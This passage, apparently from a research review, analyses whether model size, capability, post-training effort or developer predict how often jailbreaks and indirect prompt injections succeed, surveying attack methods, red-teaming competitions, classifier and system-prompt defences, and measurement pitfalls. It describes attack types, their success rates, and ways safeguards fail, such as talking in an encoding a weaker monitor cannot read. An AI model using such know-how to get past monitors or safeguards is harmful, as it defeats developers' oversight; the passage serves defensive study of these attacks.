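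Model size was almost uncorrelated with the average attack success rate, or ASR (+0.11). Larger models tended to have higher ASRs under two attacks that use long, readable texts, AutoDAN (+0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50). The correlations of ASR with training tokens and MMLU score varied by attack. A negative correlation means that models with more training tokens or higher MMLU scores tended to have lower ASRs.

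| Test | Training tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| PEZ (adds a string of odd tokens) | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| SimpleAdaptive (uses a long template) | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Crescendo (builds up over several turns) | +0.14 | +0.54 |

More capable models refused plain requests much more reliably but complied more often under the two elaborate attacks. The benefit of more training tokens disappeared under those attacks but did not clearly reverse.

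Some of the weakest models seem to have resisted elaborate attacks because they could not follow them. The two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of plain requests, but Crescendo succeeded against them only 1% and 9% of the time. The model families that resisted complex attacks best also gave the replies scored as least relevant to the attacker's goal. A longer context window made Phi-3 Mini more vulnerable to three attacks that use long prompts or conversations. Their success rates were 11 to 16 points higher against the 128,000-token version than against the 4,000-token version.

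The correlation of −0.71 for plain requests is probably partly due to confounding. The most resistant model families include Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-3, whose developers may have worked harder on both capability and safety. The study describes its analysis as largely observational for this reason.

Its Qwen3 results allow a comparison between four sizes of one model family. If Alibaba trained all four on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the 8-billion-parameter version, training the largest took about 23 times as much compute as training the smallest.

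| Qwen3 model | Plain requests | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 40.6% |

The pattern mostly matches the one across families. The larger models did better on plain requests and worse under SimpleAdaptive and Crescendo. With only 70 requests, the changes for plain requests and Crescendo are about twice their standard errors, so they are weaker evidence than the jump for SimpleAdaptive. AutoDAN does not fit the pattern, since it uses readable text but worked least well on the largest model. The average fell by less than 5 points in total, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that chance in training could produce a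 change of that size.

### The gap between attacker and target

The comparisons so far fixed the attack and varied only the target's capability. Panfilov and colleagues also varied the attacker. They used language models to attack other language models, imitating human attackers by rewriting a request after each failure or leading up to it over a conversation. They removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse. The paper covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets.

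The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro and defined the gap between an attacker and a target as

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

where A and T are the shares of questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is ahead. They then fitted

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = k × gap + m

for each target, where k shows how much the attacker gains from being more capable, and m reflects how vulnerable the target is to an equally capable attacker. Using log-odds keeps the predicted ASR between 0 and 100%.

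The most capable attacker scored about 0.62. In an invented example with k = 2 and m = 0, a target that also scores 0.62 has a gap of zero and a predicted ASR of 50%. For a target that scores 0.85, the gap in logits is 0.49 − 1.73 = −1.24, and the predicted ASR is about 8%.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success was also correlated with its scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, which suggests that skill at persuasion matters. Across targets, Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between capability and vulnerability, or a correlation of about −0.91.

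That figure leaves out four early Llama models, which resisted attacks better than their capability would predict. The remaining models may well follow a real trend, but the excluded models are the ones in which something other than capability, most likely safety training, had the largest effect. The individual fits were also weaker for two of the most capable targets, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker was far less capable than these two, so the trend has had little testing on targets much more capable than their attackers, which is the case that matters most for new systems.

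#### Relative size

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, ran a similar experiment using model size instead of capability. They simulated more than 6,000 conversations between attackers and targets of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, using requests from JailbreakBench. The average harm score rose with the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio, with a correlation of 0.51, so relative size accounted for about 26% of the variation.

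This does not show that larger targets are safer. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, log A − log T, where A and T are now the two models' sizes, so the correlation can come entirely from the attacker. If the same range of sizes appears on both sides and every attacker meets every target, then

r(ratio) = (r(attacker) − r(target)) / √2

where r(attacker) and r(target) are the correlations of harm with each model's size. A value of 0.51 means that r(attacker) − r(target) is about 0.72. Harm could correlate at +0.36 with the attacker's size and −0.36 with the target's, or at +0.72 with the attacker's and not at all with the target's.

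Harm scores in the same experiment varied more between attackers (variance 0.18) than between targets (0.10), which suggests that the attacker mattered more. The more often an attacker refused to take part, the less harm resulted (correlation −0.93). Nathanson and colleagues were therefore partly measuring which models were willing to attack, a problem that Panfilov and colleagues avoided by removing their attackers' safety training.

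### A public competition to attack AI agents

The largest test with human attackers found much less benefit from capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as a patient database or a shop's checkout. The attackers did not know which model they faced. They made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. For every model, they found at least one successful attack on every target behaviour.

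The competition's organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' GPQA scores with their average resistance to curated attacks from the competition and reported an R² of 0.097.

Zou and colleagues describe the correlation between capability and attack success rate as negative and not negligible. More capable models did slightly better, but there were too many exceptions for the correlation to be useful. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but substantially different attack success rates. This comparison slightly favours o4-mini because it was not in the original competition, so nobody had developed any of the attacks against it.

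The comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is more relevant to training compute. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger and better on capability benchmarks, though OpenAI has not published the size of either model. GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more resistant, and the two models shared many weaknesses. If the size estimate is right, GPT-4.5 probably also took far more compute to train, so the result is some evidence that additional compute alone brings little protection.

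#### How much of it was jailbreaking

Much of the competition tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaking. Of the direct attacks, in which the participant wrote to the agent as its user, 5.7% succeeded. Of the indirect injections, 27.1% did. The overall rate was 12.7%. If these are pooled rates, about a third of the attacks were indirect, but they produced about 70% of the successes:

5.7% × 0.67 + 27.1% × 0.33 ≈ 12.7%

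(27.1% × 0.33) / 12.7% ≈ 0.70

Even the direct attacks were not all typical jailbreaks. Many scenarios asked the attacker to make the agent break a rule specific to its job, such as a maximum price for insulin. General safety training may not cover such rules. The R² of 0.097 therefore applies to resistance to a mixture of attacks, and could be higher or lower for jailbreaks alone.

#### A second competition

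A later competition used only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 newer models. The correlation between GPQA score and ASR was −0.31, so R² was 0.096, almost the same as in the first competition.

Models with nearly equal GPQA scores could differ widely in attack success rate (ASR). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, ASR fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

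Neither competition had enough models to rule out a moderate relationship. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval of about −0.74 to +0.29. If the earlier R² comes from the 19 models tested on the selected attacks, the interval for the corresponding correlation is about −0.67 to +0.17. At −0.67, capability would account for nearly half of the variation.

### How 0.83 and 0.097 can both be right

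The two R² values come from tests that differ in almost every respect.

| | Panfilov and colleagues | First agent competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Language models scoring up to about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro | Nearly 2,000 people, whose best attacks the organisers reused |
| Targets | 29 models, with four left out of the R² | Leading models acting as agents |
| What counts as success | A harmful reply | Breaking a rule of the scenario, often because of hidden instructions |
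| Measure of capability | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| R² | 0.83 | 0.097 |

The most important difference is probably in the attackers. Many of the targets in the first study were more capable than any model attacking them, and a target may well recognise a weaker model's attack. The competition's organisers kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one leading model. This removed most of the attempts that a capable model would easily have recognised, which also removed much of the advantage that capability might bring.

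The range of capability also matters. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ran from fairly weak open models to o3, while the competition mostly used leading models of the time. A narrower range lowers R² even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If the spread of capability scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original width and the other sources of variation do not change, then

new R² = R² × u² / (1 − R² + R² × u²)

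Halving the spread would lower R² from 0.83 to 0.55. The spread would have to shrink to about 15% of its original width to lower R² to 0.097. The competition's models were not that similar, so differences in spread can explain only part of the gap in R².

Leaving out the four Llama models raised the first figure. It is hard to say by how much, but a single exception can have a large effect. In Young's set of ten models, adding Kimi K2 Thinking halved the correlation between active parameters and ASR.

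The outcome also differs. Recognising a harmful request takes understanding, which tends to improve with capability. An agent reading a web page has to work out whose instructions to follow, and the hidden instruction may look entirely harmless. Greater capability may help less with this, which is consistent with the very low R² in the injection-only competition.

### Predictions for a new model

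If a developer releases a model that scores well above its predecessors, the two R² values imply very different levels of confidence in a forecast of its attack success rate. The typical error of a prediction is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average. Knowing the score therefore cuts the error by 59% if R² is 0.83, but by only 5% if it is 0.097.

The capability-gap model predicts that the new model will resist existing automated attackers better, but only until attackers improve too. In the invented example, an attacker that scored 0.62 had an ASR of 8% against a target that scored 0.85. Once someone releases an open model that also scores 0.85, an attacker using it has a predicted ASR of 50% against the same target. If attackers and targets improve at the same rate in log-odds, the ASR against the newest models stays level.

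Panfilov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people, treating a human as an attacker of fixed capability, and forecast that manual attacks will become ineffective as models improve. This forecast is much less certain than the results for language models, because an exam score is a poor measure of jailbreaking skill, and people learn from each other and can use AI models to help them. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, although some systems now take them hours instead of minutes.

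The competition results suggest that a high GPQA score is little reason to expect a model to resist skilled attackers. Greater capability can even weaken a deployed system. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or encoding that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. Upgrading only the main model would then create a new vulnerability.

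The gap model also cannot predict which new models will be exceptions to the trend. The early Llama models resisted attacks better than their benchmark scores predicted, and a new model could be more or less resistant than predicted, depending on safety training that its score does not measure.

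## Post-training effort as a predictor

After two years of attacking leading systems, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, Davies likewise attributes the large improvements so far to targeted investment rather than to models becoming smarter.

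Post-training effort plausibly predicts jailbreak resistance, but this is hard to test because effort has no agreed unit and developers publish little about it. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same model with different defences.

### How long experts need

The Institute tested two systems released six months apart, and they differed in both the time and the kind of attack needed for a universal jailbreak. The Institute's expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. The table adds two other comparisons from Davies. All the times are approximate, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

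| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, on one model | 10 minutes (other requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |

The systems in the first two rows may differ in size, training compute and capability as well as in their defences. The last row is the strongest evidence because it compares a model with itself. The model's parameter count, training compute and benchmark scores are the same whatever an attacker asks for, so none of these alone can explain the 30-fold gap. Davies attributes the gap to companies' work on defending a narrow set of requests.

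The category of request may also affect jailbreak resistance. The Institute points out that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend. A developer can block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens without inconveniencing many people, but blocking questions about hacking also hinders security staff. The same amount of work might therefore provide less protection outside biology.

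Luck matters too. Suppose that an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. Two searches against equally well-defended systems would then differ by a factor of r or more with probability

2 / (1 + r)

This gives about 5% for a factor of 40, 6% for a factor of 30 and 18% for a factor of 10. If each time in the table comes from a single search, the gap between developers could easily be partly luck. The evidence for the gap between categories is stronger than the 6% alone, because the Institute has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology.

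### How the defences work

The Institute credits three kinds of defence for the progress it has seen.

Some safety training teaches a model to reason about policy, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. OpenAI first generates example answers in which the reasoning refers to the relevant safety rules. It then trains the model on these examples without giving it the rules, so the model has to learn them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that is given the rules scores the answers. A model that has learned the rule behind a refusal may be able to apply it to requests unlike its training examples, where ordinary safety training tends to fail.

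Another is a separate classifier that checks what goes into and comes out of the main model. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, because it trains them from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a recent system for cybersecurity, which works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
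2. A second language model examines the flagged traffic. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation.

Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated attackers. It can therefore improve them without retraining the main model. They make mistakes, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless work.

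The remaining defence is to find jailbreaks and fix them quickly. The Institute has done this with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures how well the repair worked against one known technique, not how hard it would be to find another jailbreak.

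All three depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The Institute notes that anyone with an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals with few resources, and that the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. A developer could put as much work into an open-weight model as into a hosted one and get much less lasting protection.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

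Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another case of fixed scale, since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos.

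Anthropic released version 5.1 in the same two forms, and its system card gives an idea of how much the safeguards matter. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials, without a jailbreak. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. When they fire, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

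Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got an exploit with help from a second, less capable model.

These tests used different tasks, so they do not show how many times harder Fable is to misuse than Mythos. But the two have identical parameters, so scale cannot explain any of the difference. The developer's total effort cannot explain it either, since Anthropic had built the classifiers and chose to apply looser ones to Mythos. Predicting a deployed system's resistance requires knowing which defences are switched on as well as how much work went into them.

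#### A cheap change with a large effect

The system card also compares models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests in seven languages, first through its programming interface with no system prompt and then with the system prompt from its consumer site, claude.ai. The table gives the share of replies that helped with the harmful request.

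| Model | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut harmful replies by a factor of 11. Without it, the worst of the four models gave only 1.7 times as many harmful replies as the best. Writing a system prompt takes far less work than training a model, so a large gain in safety does not always require much effort.

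These were plain requests, not jailbreaks. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm, which is closer to a jailbreak. In these conversations, the benefit of the system prompt depended on the subject. On child safety, the share of conversations that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately rose from 84% without the prompt to 100% with it. On elections, the share was 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

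#### When one safeguard weakens another

Defences can also interfere with each other. When Fable 5.1's cyber classifier fires, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection in coding tasks, the strongest automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Every success came from a reply by Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

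The classifier may have forwarded the requests with the most obvious attacks, so the two models may not have faced equally hard tests. Even so, a safeguard against misuse by users sent many requests to a model vulnerable to attacks by third parties. Adding a probe for injected instructions lowered the attack success rate to 12.80%.

### More training can lower resistance

System prompts and classifiers leave the model's parameters alone. Post-training changes them, and in *Risk Under Pressure* Ehghaghi and colleagues tested how resistance changes from one stage of it to the next. They used Tulu 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy after each stage. All four copies have 8 billion parameters:

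- The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, has had pretraining only.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) finally rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

The researchers attacked each copy with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing ten steps per request, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. Besides GCG, they used eight jailbreak templates and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The last column of the table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, that an attacker needed for the templates to work on half of the requests.

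| Stage | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, templates | Compute for 50% success, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

SFT made the model much harder to jailbreak, but each later stage made it somewhat easier again. After the last stage, template attacks needed only about half as much compute as after SFT. The total amount of post-training was therefore a poor predictor, since it would have ranked the final model as the most resistant. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained too few examples of attacks and that the RLVR rewards favoured answering over refusing, but they did not test either explanation.

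All four copies take the same amount of compute to run, so attack compute is a fair way to compare them. It is less fair for comparing models of different sizes. Breaking Qwen2.5 7B with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaking the 0.5-billion-parameter version, partly because the larger model takes more compute to run.

The attack success rates do not have this problem. From the smallest to the largest of the three Qwen2.5 models, the rate fell only slightly under the two attacks that need less compute, from 99% to 97% with PAIR and from 99% to 94% with templates. Under GCG it fell from 99% to 73%, which agrees with the trend that Howe and colleagues found. A roughly 15-fold increase in size lowered the success rate of templates by 5 points, while the later stages of Tulu 3's training raised it by 40 points at a fixed size.

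#### Training aimed at safety

Tulu 3's later stages were mostly meant to make the model more useful, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they did little for safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a model whose developer had added reinforcement learning specifically for safety. They compared this version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with the ordinary Qwen3-4B:

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
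|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The extra training helped against PAIR, made little difference to the final ASR with templates, and nearly doubled GCG's success rate. This is probably because the developer had trained the model on attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of odd tokens. The GCG attack was also weak. It used ten search steps, while Howe and colleagues used up to 128, so a longer search might have narrowed the difference.

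Protection also varied by subject. With templates, an attacker needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was tested without separate classifiers, so the gap must come from the model itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety datasets had over three times as many examples for some kinds of harm as for others, and think this imbalance probably contributed.

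A single 8-billion-parameter model judged all of these attacks, and none of the targets was larger than 8 billion parameters. The results still show that more post-training, or even more safety training, does not always make a model harder to jailbreak.

### Reasoning before answering

Changing how long a model reasons before it answers takes no retraining, so reasoning length should not count as post-training effort. But it can affect jailbreak resistance, so comparisons of post-training effort need to hold it constant.

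The evidence on whether more reasoning at answer time improves jailbreak resistance is mixed. Longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more resistant in its 2025 study, but switching reasoning on helped some models and hurt others in the A.X K2 report. In the first agent competition, resistance had only a limited correlation with the amount of computation used when answering.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card adds results for two models that can run either way. Gray Swan's automated attackers tested both models against indirect prompt injection, with no injection probes in place.

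| Test | Opus 5 with reasoning | Opus 5 without | Sonnet 5 with reasoning | Sonnet 5 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

The attack success rate was lower with reasoning in four of the six comparisons. Most strikingly, reasoning halved the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5. Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning against the same attacker. Its results are harder to interpret because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in its place in the older coding test, whereas Sonnet 5 answered all of its own.

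Gray Swan discovered that in earlier tests of Claude 5 models, the runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, because the default had changed. Those comparisons therefore could not have shown an effect of reasoning, even if there was one.

Reasoning may improve jailbreak resistance only if a model has learned to apply it to safety. Deliberative alignment trains a model to check requests against policy as it reasons. A model that learned to reason mainly by solving mathematics problems might instead work out what a disguised request means and then answer it. This would explain why the results differ so much between models, but testing it would require training the same model in both ways.

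### Developer identity as a stand-in for effort

Some researchers who lack direct figures for post-training effort use the developer's name as a substitute. Failure First, a research project on the safety of AI in robots and other physical systems, did this for 21 models from 12 developers. It reports that the developer explains 65.3% of the variation in attack success rate and parameter count explains 1.1%, and concludes that the developer is 57.5 times as predictive as size.

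The first figure is much less impressive than it looks. It is a statistic called eta squared (η²), which is the variation between the developers' averages divided by the total variation. With few models per developer, η² is high even if the developer makes no difference. In the extreme case of one model per developer, each average is just that model's ASR, and η² is always 100%. If k is the number of developers and n the number of models, the value to expect from chance alone is

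(k − 1) / (n − 1) = 11 / 20 = 55%

This calculation assumes that Failure First treated each model as one data point, as its stated sample size of 21 models suggests. If it had used thousands of individual replies, n would be far larger and chance would contribute almost nothing. The average ASRs it reports, from 9.0% for the most resistant developer to 38.8% for the least, also support the assumption. Differences of that size could explain at most about 13% of the variation between individual replies, because each attack either succeeds or fails and most of the variation lies within each developer.

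An η² of 65.3% is therefore only about 10 points above what chance would produce. If the developer had no effect, a value at least that high would turn up about a quarter of the time. The usual correction for the number of groups reduces the figure to

1 − (1 − 0.653) × 20 / 9 ≈ 0.23

or 23%. The same correction reduces the figure for size to zero. The developer may well matter more than size, as HarmBench and several other studies suggest, but the ratio of 57.5 mostly reflects the fact that the analysis gave developers 11 adjustable numbers and size only one.

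Failure First also acknowledges that it tested different developers partly with different prompts, so some of the remaining 23% could come from the prompts.

A developer's name is a poor measure of effort. In the same data, OpenAI's models had ASRs from 15.3% to 51.7%, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst developers' averages. Fable and Mythos come from the same developer and are the same model. Developers also differ in ways unrelated to safety work, such as their pretraining data.

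The larger problem is circular reasoning. Failure First describes Google and Anthropic as having "over-invested" in safety because their models had lower ASRs than their sizes predicted, and Nvidia as having under-invested because its models had higher ones. It had no separate figures for what any of them spent on safety. If low ASRs are the only evidence of high effort, effort will always appear to explain resistance. The UK AI Security Institute knows something about what developers did because it has worked with them on their defences, but it publishes no measure of that work, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

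### Measuring effort directly

To find out whether effort predicts resistance, researchers need a measure of it that does not depend on the outcome. Several are possible, and each has faults:

- The compute used for safety training has a clear unit, and a developer could easily record it. In the adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues, more of it did bring lower attack success rates. But it leaves out human work, and would give almost no credit to a system prompt. It also treats all safety training as equally good, although the safety training of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL helped against one attack and hurt against another.
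- The number of safety examples includes some of the human work. It says nothing about which harms they cover or about their quality, although the choice of examples made a large difference in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.
- The hours that people spend looking for jailbreaks before release include work that the other two miss. An hour from an expert is worth more than an hour from a beginner, however, and finding a jailbreak protects nobody until the developer fixes it. Hours can also mean two different things. Time spent on attacks before release is effort, while the time a tester needs to break the finished system is the result that effort should predict.

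Any measure of post-training effort would also need a date. Davies observes that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress, so 1,000 hours of work done in 2024 may protect a model less against today's attacks than it did against the attacks of that year.

The cleanest experiment would start from pretrained models of several sizes and give copies of each different amounts of the same safety training. Testers would then attack every copy without knowing which one they had. This would show how much extra safety training is needed to match the benefit, if any, of making the model ten times larger, and whether that amount depends on the attack, as the results for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL suggest it might.

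Commercial developers are unlikely to release such a set of models, but they could give an outside tester their figures for compute, examples and hours before the tests begin. The tester could then record a prediction for each system and category of request and compare it with the time experts actually needed.

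## Whether attack success rates can be compared between models

Differences between tests limit how well any measure of scale can predict attack success rates. If these differences cause half of the variation in a set of rates and are unrelated to the models, even a perfect predictor of resistance would explain only the other half, an R² of 0.5. Test differences that correlate with model size are a bigger problem, because they can make resistance appear to change with size when it doesn't.

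### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Researchers observe a rate in one sample but want to draw conclusions about a wider quantity, the estimand. In a jailbreak test, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model, which has three parts:

- criteria that define which replies count as a success
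- a distribution of harmful requests that an attacker might make
- the attacker's conditions, such as resources and access to the model

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities they are meant to estimate be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. An ASR fails this condition if the judge misapplies the criteria or if the requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten published prompts that were supposed to elicit violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that answering them would clearly break the rules in only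 one case.

Their main example of incoherence is a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The new attack sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG sampled only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap is little evidence that the new attack is better.

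### Two results for DeepSeek

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, DeepSeek-V3 had an attack success rate of 12.0%, one of the lowest in the study. In Young's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 99%. The two versions have the same total and active parameter counts, so neither count can explain the difference.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400, from AdvBench and HarmBench | 100, from JailbreakBench |
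| Attack | Published templates | A language model that adapts to refusals |
| Messages per request | 1 | About 7 on average, stopping at the first success |
| Judge | A separate classifier | DeepSeek V3.1 itself |
| ASR | 12.0% | 99% |

The change of version could explain some of this. DeepSeek may have changed its post-training in a way that weakened refusals, but the two studies share no test that would show whether it did.

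The change of test could explain nearly all of DeepSeek's 87-point gap, because Llama 3.1 70B shows a gap of about 80 points with no change of version. Llama's ASR was 17.4% under Pal's templates. Young quotes an ASR of 97% for the same model from the original TEMPEST paper, which used the same 100 requests and a similar attack.

It is less clear which part of the test affected the success rate. Successful conversations with DeepSeek V3.1 lasted only 1.6 turns on average, so the attacking model's choice of prompts and its parallel attempts probably mattered more than long conversations. Running both versions through both tests would separate the effect of the version from the effect of the test.

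### The number of attempts

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% after ten independent attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. Two equally resistant models could therefore have very different attack success rates if one faced a single attempt and the other a hundred.

Real attempts do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the chance of success varies across requests with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

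ASR ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ASR rises slowly. The table shows three invented models, all with an ASR of 5% on one attempt. The later figures come from the exact version of the formula.

| How the chance of success varies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
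|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Moderately (α = 1, β = 19) | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Widely (α = 0.2, β = 3.8) | 5% | 24% | 49% |

These models would score the same on a test that allows one attempt, but 50 points apart on a test that allows a hundred. If a model's size affects how widely its chances of being jailbroken vary, the apparent effect of size will depend on the number of attempts allowed.

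The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with a method that randomly alters letters and with one that adds a learned string. The letter method did worse after one attempt but better after 15, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the string method. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Researchers may therefore be able to convert an ASR from one number of attempts to another if they publish results for each request.

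Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who learns from refusals may do better on later attempts, but repeating a failed idea gains little. Models assigned the same number of attempts may also face different numbers of attacks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small study, the attacking model refused to write three of up to ten attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than planned.

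Attack success rates also depend on how random a model's replies are. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from Llama 2 at different levels of randomness, the average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness, because more requests had some small chance of success.

### Floors and ceilings

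An attack that almost never works, or almost always does, can hide a real effect of size. Suppose that a large model has a quarter of a small model's odds of being jailbroken, whatever the attack:

| Attack | ASR, small model | ASR, large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Very strong | 99% | 96% | 3 points |

With 100 requests per model, only the moderate attack would reveal the benefit.

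*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attack success rates near the floor. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Chance is very unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference in samples this large. But a study with only 100 attempts per model would have had about an 80% chance of recording no successes against either. In Young's study, rates were instead near the ceiling, at 96% or above for six of ten models.

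### When the judge makes mistakes

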